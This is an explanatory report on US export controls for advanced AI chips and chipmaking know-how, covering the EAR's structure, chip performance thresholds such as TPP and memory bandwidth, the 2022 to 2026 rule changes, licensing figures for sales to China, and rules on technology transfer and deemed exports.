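# AI export controls: technology transfer, hardware and the use of compute

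## What is an export control, and what can it be attached to?

An export control is a law that requires people to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or giving them to certain recipients. States have long used such laws to keep weapons materials and military technology from adversaries, and they coordinate some of their lists of controlled items through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since October 2022, the United States has applied export controls to the chips used to train and run advanced AI. Japan and the Netherlands control the export of advanced chipmaking machines under their own laws, but the American rules go furthest.

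The permission takes the form of a license. Export controls are mostly not bans, though people often talk about them as if they were. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs controls on civilian and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead without a license unless the regulations expressly require one. According to BIS's *General Information*, only a "relatively small percentage" of the exports under its authority need a license application.

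When an exporter needs a license, BIS announces in advance whether it is inclined to approve or deny the application, or will decide case by case. When BIS (2023) revised the AI chip rules, it set a presumption of approval for most destinations and a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license for those chips but had a better chance of getting one. A presumption of denial is close to a ban in practice, though officials can still approve individual applications without changing the rule.

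### The parts of the American system

These controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules were previously based on a 1979 act that was never permanent, and when it lapsed, presidents used emergency powers to keep them in force. The 2018 act became law on 13 August 2018 and gave the rules a permanent legal basis, as *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018) reported at the time. Under the act, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are long and technical and use many words in slightly different senses than they have elsewhere.

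The most important term is "item", which BIS defines as commodities, software and technology. A commodity is a physical thing, such as a chip or a server. Software means programs, including those engineers use to lay out a chip. Technology means information people need to develop, make or use something, such as a process recipe for a chip factory. The regulations don't cover information that its owner has published without restriction, or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

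Under this scheme, chips are plainly commodities, but model weights are harder to classify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the January 2025 rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put the weights of certain advanced closed models under a technology code. BIS left the rule unenforced from May 2025 and deleted the code in November 2026.

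Those codes are Export Control Classification Numbers, or ECCNs, which BIS publishes in the Commerce Control List. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A stands for hardware, and the last three digits identify the specific entry within that group. A D in second place marks software and an E marks technology, so 3E001 covers know-how in the electronics category. The entry 4A090 covers computers that contain the controlled chips. An item that falls under the regulations but has no entry on the list is labeled EAR99, and most such items can be exported without a license.

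Export controls can apply to several kinds of movement. A US company that ships a server from California to Singapore is exporting it. If the buyer sends it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport. If the Malaysian owner then sells it to another Malaysian firm, that is an in-country transfer. An export can also take place inside the United States, when someone shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague (a "deemed export").

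BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. The definition does not require the item to move. If a data center buys chips to serve a local bank and later uses them for a different kind of work, a transfer may have taken place even though the chips never left their racks. BIS relied on this when it wrote its rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a later change of use at a data center can trigger the license requirement.

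### Chips made abroad

American jurisdiction over a chip that a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese buyer takes more explaining than jurisdiction over a server in California. Without jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, the AI controls would be weak, because factories outside the United States make most advanced AI chips.

An item can fall under the EAR in four main ways: it is in the United States; it is of US origin, wherever it now is; it is foreign-made but contains more than a minimal share of controlled American content; or it is the foreign "direct product" of American technology or software. The minimal share is generally 25 percent of the item's value, or 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations, though for some sensitive items any amount of controlled content is enough.

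The last of these is the foreign direct product rule, which has a version for advanced computing. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes a chip fast enough to fall under 3A090. The chip comes within the EAR if it is the direct product of technology or software under specified ECCNs, such as a chip-design program, or if the plant that made it, or any "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software. BIS counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, as a major component, so a single machine can be enough to bring the chip within the EAR. This can happen even if the chip contains no American parts and neither the buyer nor the seller is in the United States. Because advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American tools and design software, it is hard to see how a leading-edge AI chip could fall outside the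 rule.

The rule applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. But an item that is subject to the EAR does not always require a license. For example, a 3A090 chip that goes from Taiwan to a French company is subject to the EAR, but whether the seller needs a license depends on what triggers the requirement.

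### Three triggers

A license requirement can depend on what the item is, who receives it, or what it is for.

An item-based control depends on both the item and its destination. The exporter finds the item's ECCN and looks up the country to see whether a license is required. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5, which comes up often in AI policy, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS lists Macau separately, so many rules use the phrase "D:5 or Macau". In November 2026 BIS restored the license requirement for AI chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it saw a risk that chips sent there might be diverted to places or users not licensed to have them.

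Even when the list and the country together require a license, an exporter who meets every condition of a license exception can ship without applying to BIS for one. These exceptions are standing permissions that cover, for example, certain temporary exports and replacement parts.

Export controls can also attach to the recipient. BIS keeps an Entity List of named companies, institutes and people, and an exporter who deals with one of them may need a license for items that anyone else in the same city could buy without one. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send AI chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made explicit in May 2026 that this rule applies wherever the company itself is located. The Singapore subsidiary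 of a Beijing firm is therefore treated much like the Beijing firm for this purpose.

An end-use control depends on what the exporter knows about how somebody will use the item. One that BIS introduced in October 2022 concerns supercomputers, at first in China and Macau and since 2023 in all D:5 countries. A chip too slow for 3A090 can still require a license if the seller knows that it will go into such a supercomputer. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and allows investigators to infer that awareness from a person's willful avoidance of the facts, so a seller gets no protection from deliberately not asking where the servers are going. License exceptions are of little help, since they generally lift only the controls based on the item and its destination.

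What an exporter must do to comply depends heavily on the trigger. Anyone with a data sheet can classify a chip, and the answer will be the same next year. Finding out who owns a company takes research, and the answer can change when shares are sold. For an end-use control, the exporter has to predict, on the day of shipment, what somebody else will do with the chip. BIS has used all of these approaches for AI, and the October 2022 rule already included both item-based and end-use controls.

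### Why a service fits badly

All of these controls are built around an item that goes to somebody. When a company rents out computing power over the internet, the chip stays where it was. The customer sends in data and instructions and gets back results, which are usually not on any control list. The chip may be controlled, but there is no shipment for an item-based control to cover. The customer is not the chip's recipient either, because the data center still holds it. An end-use control comes closer to covering the rental, but it usually attaches to the sale of the hardware, which may have happened two years before the customer signed up.

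In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule narrows that position without abandoning it. Formally, the license it requires is still for the export, reexport or transfer of chips, and the computing service is relevant only as the chips' intended use.

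This gap is specific to the EAR. The State Department's rules on military goods cover "defense services" by name. The EAR do restrict some services by Americans, wherever they are, but only those that support certain activities, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, military intelligence in certain countries including China and, since October 2022, the production of advanced chips in China. Training a large language model for a Chinese internet company is not, on its face, one of these activities.

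### Speed, installed capacity and cumulative compute

The word "compute" causes as much trouble as the word "export". People use it for three quantities that behave quite differently.

Speed is the number of operations that one chip can perform each second. The chip's design sets the maximum. The American rules measure speed using total processing performance (TPP), which also accounts for the size of the numbers the chip works on.

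Installed capacity is the combined maximum speed of all the chips at a site or held by one user. It is a rate, measured in operations per second, and it is the same whether the chips are running at full speed or switched off.

Cumulative compute is the number of operations actually performed over some period. It is a total, with no "per second" in it:

cumulative compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

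Utilisation is the fraction of their maximum speed that the chips achieve on average. It is below 1 in any real system because chips have to wait for data, for other chips and for new jobs.

Suppose 1,000 identical chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second (a round number chosen for the arithmetic) and run at 40 percent utilisation. One developer uses them for a day and another uses them for a year. A third developer uses ten times as many chips for a tenth of a year.

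| | 1,000 chips, 1 day | 1,000 chips, 365 days | 10,000 chips, 36.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip (operations per second) | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Installed capacity (operations per second) | 10^18 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| Cumulative compute (operations) | about 3.5 × 10^22 | about 1.3 × 10^25 | about 1.3 × 10^25 |

The two developers with 1,000 chips have the same capacity, but the one who runs them for a year does 365 times as much computing as the one who runs them for a day. A regulator who counted only chips could not tell them apart. The developer with 10,000 chips has ten times the capacity but does no more computing than the one who runs 1,000 for a year. A limit on capacity would restrict the larger cluster more, although both developers could use the same amount of computing to train their models. Capacity still matters because it determines how soon a result arrives,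 and eleven months is a long time in a race between developers. But a regulator cannot work out the total computing from capacity without also knowing the utilisation and the time.

In principle, a control can attach to any of these quantities. Entry 3A090 concerns the chip and its performance. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12,000,000 *aggregate* TPP, which measures capacity by adding up the speeds of many chips. It doesn't account for duration, so using that capacity for an afternoon counts the same as using it for a year. To limit cumulative compute, a government would need to know how the chips were used after they arrived, which customs forms don't record.

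### What the AI controls are for

BIS (2023) said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies it needs to modernize its military. It reasoned that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips and supercomputers to build such models. The 2023 revision also extended several of the controls to the other countries under a US arms embargo. For the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) gave a narrower purpose, to stop people from getting around the existing limits through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster describes the policy since 2022 more broadly than BIS did in 2023, as an effort to keep companies based in China from getting the compute to develop and deploy frontier AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes.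 On either account, the controls are aimed at what Chinese developers would do with chips over weeks or months of running them, but BIS began by defining which chips to control.

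## How do the rules decide which chips are controlled?

The United States limited computer exports by speed long before it controlled AI chips. In the 1990s officials rated each machine by its composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of operations per second and adjusted for the length of the numbers the machine worked on. In 1996 a seller needed a license to send a computer rated above 2,000 to a military buyer in a country such as China or Russia. Ordinary computers soon passed that limit, and by 2002 the United States had raised it to 190,000.

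In 2006 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched its measure of computer performance to adjusted peak performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, also uses this measure. It adds up the 64-bit operations that a computer's processors can perform each second, giving more weight to processors built to work on long rows of numbers at once. It suits weather forecasting and weapons simulation, which need very precise numbers, but neural networks work well with much less precise ones. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when BIS wrote the first AI rule, performs at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second but 312 trillion 16-bit operations. Adjusted peak performance doesn't count the 16-bit operations, so it greatly understates the chip's capacity for AI work.

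### The October 2022 test

BIS therefore wrote a new entry, 3A090, which covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap intermediate results, so a slow connection leaves chips idle while they wait for data.

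The A100 scored 4,992 on speed and had an interconnect of exactly 600 GB/s, so it was just inside the control. Because the test required both conditions, Nvidia needed to change only one. It introduced the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 GB/s, in November 2022, and later the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same cut. Both chips kept their full speed on AI arithmetic. Nvidia could lawfully sell them to China for about a year, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A slower interconnect makes training less efficient, but engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, as DeepSeek described doing.

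### TPP and performance density

In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect condition and rewrote 3A090 to use two figures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Some companies had complained that only specialists could follow the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said the rewrite was partly meant to simplify the calculations.

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

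MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. These steps make up nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula doubles this number because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' datasheets already count both, so multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length gives the same result. The A100's 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second give 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second give 624 × 8 = 4,992. When different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

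The rule uses a chip's ordinary, "dense" speed, but Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" speed that is twice as high. Recent Nvidia chips reach the sparse speed by skipping some multiplications when half of the numbers in a model are zero, in a fixed pattern. The H100's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a footnote marks this as the sparse speed. The dense speed is therefore about 989 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Using the sparse speed by mistake would double the TPP.

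Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters, excluding any area made with older, flat transistors. The thresholds use both figures.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

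A chip needs to fit only one row to be controlled. The .a entry covers the most capable chips, and the .b entry covers a tier below. Chips in the .b entry can qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which an exporter tells BIS about a planned sale to China and waits to hear whether it may go ahead. Chips with a TPP under 4,800 fall outside both entries if they are not designed or marketed for data centers. That condition concerns the maker's intentions, so the test does not rest wholly on measurements.

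Here is how four data center chips come out, using dense 16-bit speeds from Nvidia's published specifications:

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a, by 4 percent |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | below both entries |
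| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | roughly 1,600 | about 22 | 3A090.a |

The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the chips they came from, so the 2023 rule caught both.

Without the density rows, a manufacturer could sell small chips that each stay under the TPP limit, and the buyer could combine many of them. The density limit makes this expensive, because a slow chip avoids control only if it is also large. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 needs a density below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. Chipmaking machines cannot print a single piece much larger than about 850 square millimeters. A single-piece data center chip therefore has to stay under a TPP of 2,400, and to get close to that limit it needs about 750 square millimeters to keep its density below 3.2.

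Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just within the limits of the 2023 rule, with a TPP of 2,368 on 814 square millimeters of silicon. It has as much silicon as an H100 but 15 percent of the speed. The rule worked well as a limit on arithmetic, since a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. But neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory.

### Why memory matters

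A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read from memory all the weights that the model uses. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it can multiply. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to 57. The H20 can therefore be faster at this task, even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

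The advantage shrinks when the chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once and use them to generate every user's next token. Then arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, as it usually is in training and in processing a long prompt. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models. Running models has become more important for the most capable systems, because they work through a problem at length before answering and developers train them partly on their own output.

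AI chips get these reading speeds from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. BIS began controlling the stacks themselves in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The new entry, 3A090.c, covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter, a threshold that every stack then in production exceeded. Companies had to comply by 31 December 2024. The control targeted Chinese firms such as Huawei that design their own AI processors and need foreign memory for them.

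The control on high-bandwidth memory did not cover memory that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still ship H20s to China with 96 gigabytes of it in each. The government closed that gap in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia. The regulations allow BIS to tell an individual company that it needs a license for a particular product, and according to Nvidia the letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. A few months later the government said it would grant licenses for the H20.

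### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is the same, about 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. The BIS rule that followed in January 2026 left 3A090 unchanged and added a second, higher set of limits. Chips can get case-by-case review if their TPP is under 21,000 and their "total DRAM bandwidth" is under 6,500 GB/s.

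DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is one form of it. The bandwidth total covers all the memory a chip reads from, whether or not it is in the same package. The only exception is memory the chip reaches over its interconnect, whose bandwidth must be included in the interconnect figure, which the exporter must also report. A designer therefore can't hide bandwidth by moving the memory elsewhere.

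BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit chips that already existed. The B200 exceeds both limits.

A qualifying chip gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also meets a long list of conditions, most of them unrelated to speed.

**Supply.** The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The rule's introduction applies this limit to the number of units, while the legal text applies it to aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The two measures are equivalent for a single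 chip model because every unit has the same TPP.

The limit is half of the chip's American sales, counted from the day it first shipped. A company that has sold a million units in the United States could send 500,000 to China. The rule also discourages redesigns like the one that produced the H20, because a chip made only for China has no American sales and its limit would be zero.

**Testing.** An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves, but may test a sample it picks from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale. It confirms that the chips' total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application stated.

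The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, to companies on the Entity List, or into work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The buyer may not give any such party remote access to them. The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and the site's physical security, along with a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or belong to companies from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass on model weights trained on them to a user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

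These last conditions cover who uses the chip, over what connection, and what happens to the resulting model. A laboratory in the United States can measure a chip's TPP, but for the customer checks, the exporter passes on what a company in China has told it. BIS said it would routinely confirm the accuracy of the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but it didn't say what those would be once the chips were in a Chinese data center.

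The change also applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A shipment directly from a factory in Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, and so does one to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. The policy is more lenient towards a Chinese company at home than towards its subsidiary abroad, although BIS would presumably find it easier to inspect a site in Malaysia. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can send them to China, and they incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

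### What BIS has licensed and what has arrived

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing information publicly. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that might be fronts for chip smuggling.

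*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) covers approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. Suppliers got approval to sell 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to BYD. The Pentagon considers all four companies linked to the Chinese military and lists them as such. That list is separate from the Entity List, and being on it does not by itself rule out a license. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. That percentage is right for approvals (272,000 of 879,000), but the documents do not show how many of those chips the suppliers shipped.

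The approvals are large relative to the rule's 50 percent limit. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s and Nvidia delivered every one, it would need to have shipped about 1.76 million H200s to American customers to comply. Some were actually MI325X chips, which have their own limit. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The Commerce Department points to the rule's extra security requirements, and Nvidia says its licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

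Far fewer chips have reached Chinese data centers. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200 and that none had received any. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has restricted H200 imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries, on condition that most of the chips the United States had approved for each company stay outside the mainland.

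That condition is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which favors users inside China. Hong Kong is one of the few places that satisfy both governments, because American export law treats it as part of China. In November, AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

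Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and that it had since stopped shipping them. It gave no reason. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips reported to be in storage, the average price would have been at most $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Most of the stored chips were therefore probably not part of that quarter's sales, though the storage figure, which Nvidia has not confirmed, may also be too high. In either case, the number of licenses does not reliably show how much computing Chinese companies have gained from the January rule.

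### Chips without a datasheet

All of these tests depend on somebody knowing the chip's specifications and reporting them honestly. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know what a chip is for or how fast it will run once another company has packaged it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, although Huawei is on the Entity List. The silicon matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei.

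BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. Under the rule, when a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, BIS now presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The company needs a license unless it can rebut the presumption.

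There were three ways to do that. The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, and others count as "authorized" for a time under terms that BIS extended in April 2026. In the other two, the company that packages the chip, either the foundry itself or a packaging company on BIS's approved list, confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

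BIS chose transistor count because a foundry can estimate it from the silicon's area and manufacturing process, without knowing how the circuit works. But transistor count is only a rough guide to speed. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and a TPP of 4,992, while the H100 has 80 billion and a TPP more than three times as high. At the H100's ratio, a chip would need only about 24 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800. An efficient design could therefore stay under the transistor limit and still be fast enough to fall under 3A090.a.

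Under the November 2026 rule, foundries can no longer use the two transistor routes for some designers. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, the restriction covers any designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a country for which the rule requires a license for AI chips, such as China or Singapore. Such a designer needs approved or authorized status, or the foundry needs a license. The article gives the aim as stopping Chinese companies from setting up a firm in Southeast Asia that orders AI chips in pieces, each below the transistor limit. BIS, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the aim more generally as overseeing companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

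The rules also burden firms that don't work on AI. Small chip designers without approved status had relied on the transistor routes. Now a small company in Singapore that designs a networking chip on a modern process, for example, has to apply for approval or find a foundry willing to seek a license. 이 expects Korean foundries and packaging companies to lose business. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

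With this change, the control works somewhat differently than it did at first. For a designer in one of these countries, it depends first on who the company is and who owns it. The chip's performance matters only if somebody applies for a license.

### How well does a speed limit work?

The case for a threshold based on a chip's datasheet is mostly practical. An exporter can work out TPP in a minute, a laboratory can confirm it before the chip leaves the country, and the result doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty. No alternative comes close on these points, and it would be a mistake to abandon datasheet thresholds because they have had faults.

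Manufacturers have designed chips to fall just within each set of limits: the A800 and H800 under the 2022 rule, and the H20 under the 2023 one. But Nvidia had to give up more performance each time. The A800 had a third less interconnect speed than the A100 and the same arithmetic speed, while the H20 had 85 percent less arithmetic speed than the H100. A threshold that measures several things at once makes it harder to design around the rules, and BIS has been moving in that direction by adding performance density and then memory. However, BIS took about a year to respond to the A800 and longer to respond to the H20, and Chinese companies kept whatever they had bought in the meantime.

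The ageing of the threshold is harder to deal with. In October 2022, the TPP threshold of 4,800 was just below the score of one of the best chips on the market. The B200's TPP is seven and a half times that threshold. If BIS leaves the threshold alone, the gap between what Chinese companies and everyone else can buy freely grows every year, which is arguably the purpose of the policy. But the controls also start to cover ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company had to make a slower version for Chinese gamers. If BIS raises the threshold to keep up with the market, as officials did in the 1990s, it lets through chips that it recently considered dangerous. The January 2026 rule is a compromise that kept the old threshold but opened a path to a license for some chips with more than four times that TPP.

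TPP measures only what one chip can do in one second at its peak, a fault that no adjustment to the thresholds can fix. A developer with 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would need about 293 days to train a model with 10^26 operations of cumulative compute. The H20 was below every threshold when Nvidia designed it, but a company with 67,000 H20s would have about the same total capacity and could finish the training in about the same time, if it could keep that many chips equally busy.

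BIS has tried to make up for this by counting chips. The 50 percent limit in the January 2026 rule applies to each product, the AI Diffusion Rule would have set limits for whole countries, and the November 2026 rule sets them for data centers. All three limit installed capacity rather than how long the chips run.

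## How do the rules control the transfer of know-how?

Limits on finished chips don't stop a country from learning to make its own, and a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn. In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, argued that export controls focused too much on products and too little on the know-how to design and manufacture them. After know-how, it gave most weight to "keystone" equipment, the machines a production line can't do without. The current rules cover know-how, machines and products, but for AI they rely mostly on controlling finished chips.

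### What counts as technology

BIS defines technology to include the information needed to make, use, install, maintain or repair an item. It can be a blueprint, a formula, a design file, a conversation, or something a visitor learns by looking at a machine. If an engineer modifies an existing design, the result is a new item with its own technology, which the exporter has to classify separately.

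The rules require a license mainly for technology closely connected to an item on the Commerce Control List. The *General Technology Note* on the University of Washington's site limits these controls to technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. The regulations define "required" technology as the part that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. The detailed layout of the arithmetic units that bring a chip above a TPP of 4,800 probably meets this definition, but a course on circuit design doesn't, even if every designer of AI chips has taken it.

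The AI-related technology and software on the list mostly concern designing and making chips. Entry 3E001 covers know-how for developing and producing both the chips in 3A090 and many of the machines that make advanced chips. Entry 3D001 covers related software. Since August 2022, 3D006 has covered software for designing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, which manufacturers use in their most advanced processes. The list has no entry for the methods of training a large language model. BIS came closest in January 2020, when it put a temporary control on software for training neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images.

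One provision applies to know-how that leaves China. A Chinese company that designs an AI chip usually draws the layout with American software, and it has to send that layout to a foundry. Under BIS's advanced computing rule, the layout can be a "direct product" of the software, which brings it within the EAR even though Chinese engineers created it in China. BIS can therefore require a license before the company sends it to a foundry in Taiwan.

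### Files, passwords and conversations

An engineer in Texas who emails a controlled process recipe to a colleague in Seoul, or reads it out to them over the phone, has exported it to South Korea.

Storing technology on a foreign server isn't an export if the file is unclassified, has end-to-end encryption of a specified standard, and isn't deliberately stored in a D:5 country. But anyone who hands over the password, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same permission as for sending the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) introduced the term "access information" for passwords and the like when it rewrote the basic definitions for electronic transfers.

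Many design programs stop working unless the supplier regularly renews a digital key, and these keys have their own rule. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security specified that a key has the same classification as the software or hardware it unlocks. If a customer is added to the Entity List after buying a program, the supplier may need a license to renew the key. The control can therefore affect software the customer already has, but not a stolen design file, which needs no renewal.

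BIS can also restrict exports of design software by letter. In May 2025 it told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers, that they needed licenses to sell such software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce.

### Deemed exports

BIS treats a deemed export as an export to the foreign colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, so their employers need no license. For software, only the release of source code (the form that programmers read and write) is a deemed export, so letting a foreign colleague run the finished program doesn't count as one.

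The deemed export rule matters a great deal to chip companies, which employ many foreign engineers. But BIS excluded deemed exports from the license requirement it created in October 2022 for AI chips and related technology. Under that requirement, a Chinese engineer in California could work on a design that the company would need a license to email to the same engineer in Shanghai. Older control list entries, such as 3E002 on certain processor designs, still covered some of this work.

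If that engineer later moves to Shanghai and passes controlled technology to a new employer, the transfer is an export and needs a license. This requirement is hard to enforce because the customs service can't inspect what somebody remembers.

### Americans at Chinese chip plants

An American can help a Chinese chip plant without exporting anything American, for example by installing a Japanese machine that is outside the EAR. Since October 2022 BIS has therefore restricted what "US persons" may do. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States.

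Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, a US person needs a license to authorize the shipment of items outside the EAR to Chinese-owned plants in China that make "advanced-node" chips, to deliver such items there, or to service them there. For logic chips, "advanced-node" generally means a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. For certain chipmaking machines, the shipping limits apply whatever the plant makes. The same limits apply to Macau and the other D:5 countries, and BIS reviews most license applications with a presumption of denial.

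Since "item" includes technology, the rule also covers an American who gives such a plant a foreign process recipe. But it excludes clerical work and anything not directly related to providing or servicing specific items, so it probably doesn't cover an American who advises a Chinese plant on how to organize its shifts.

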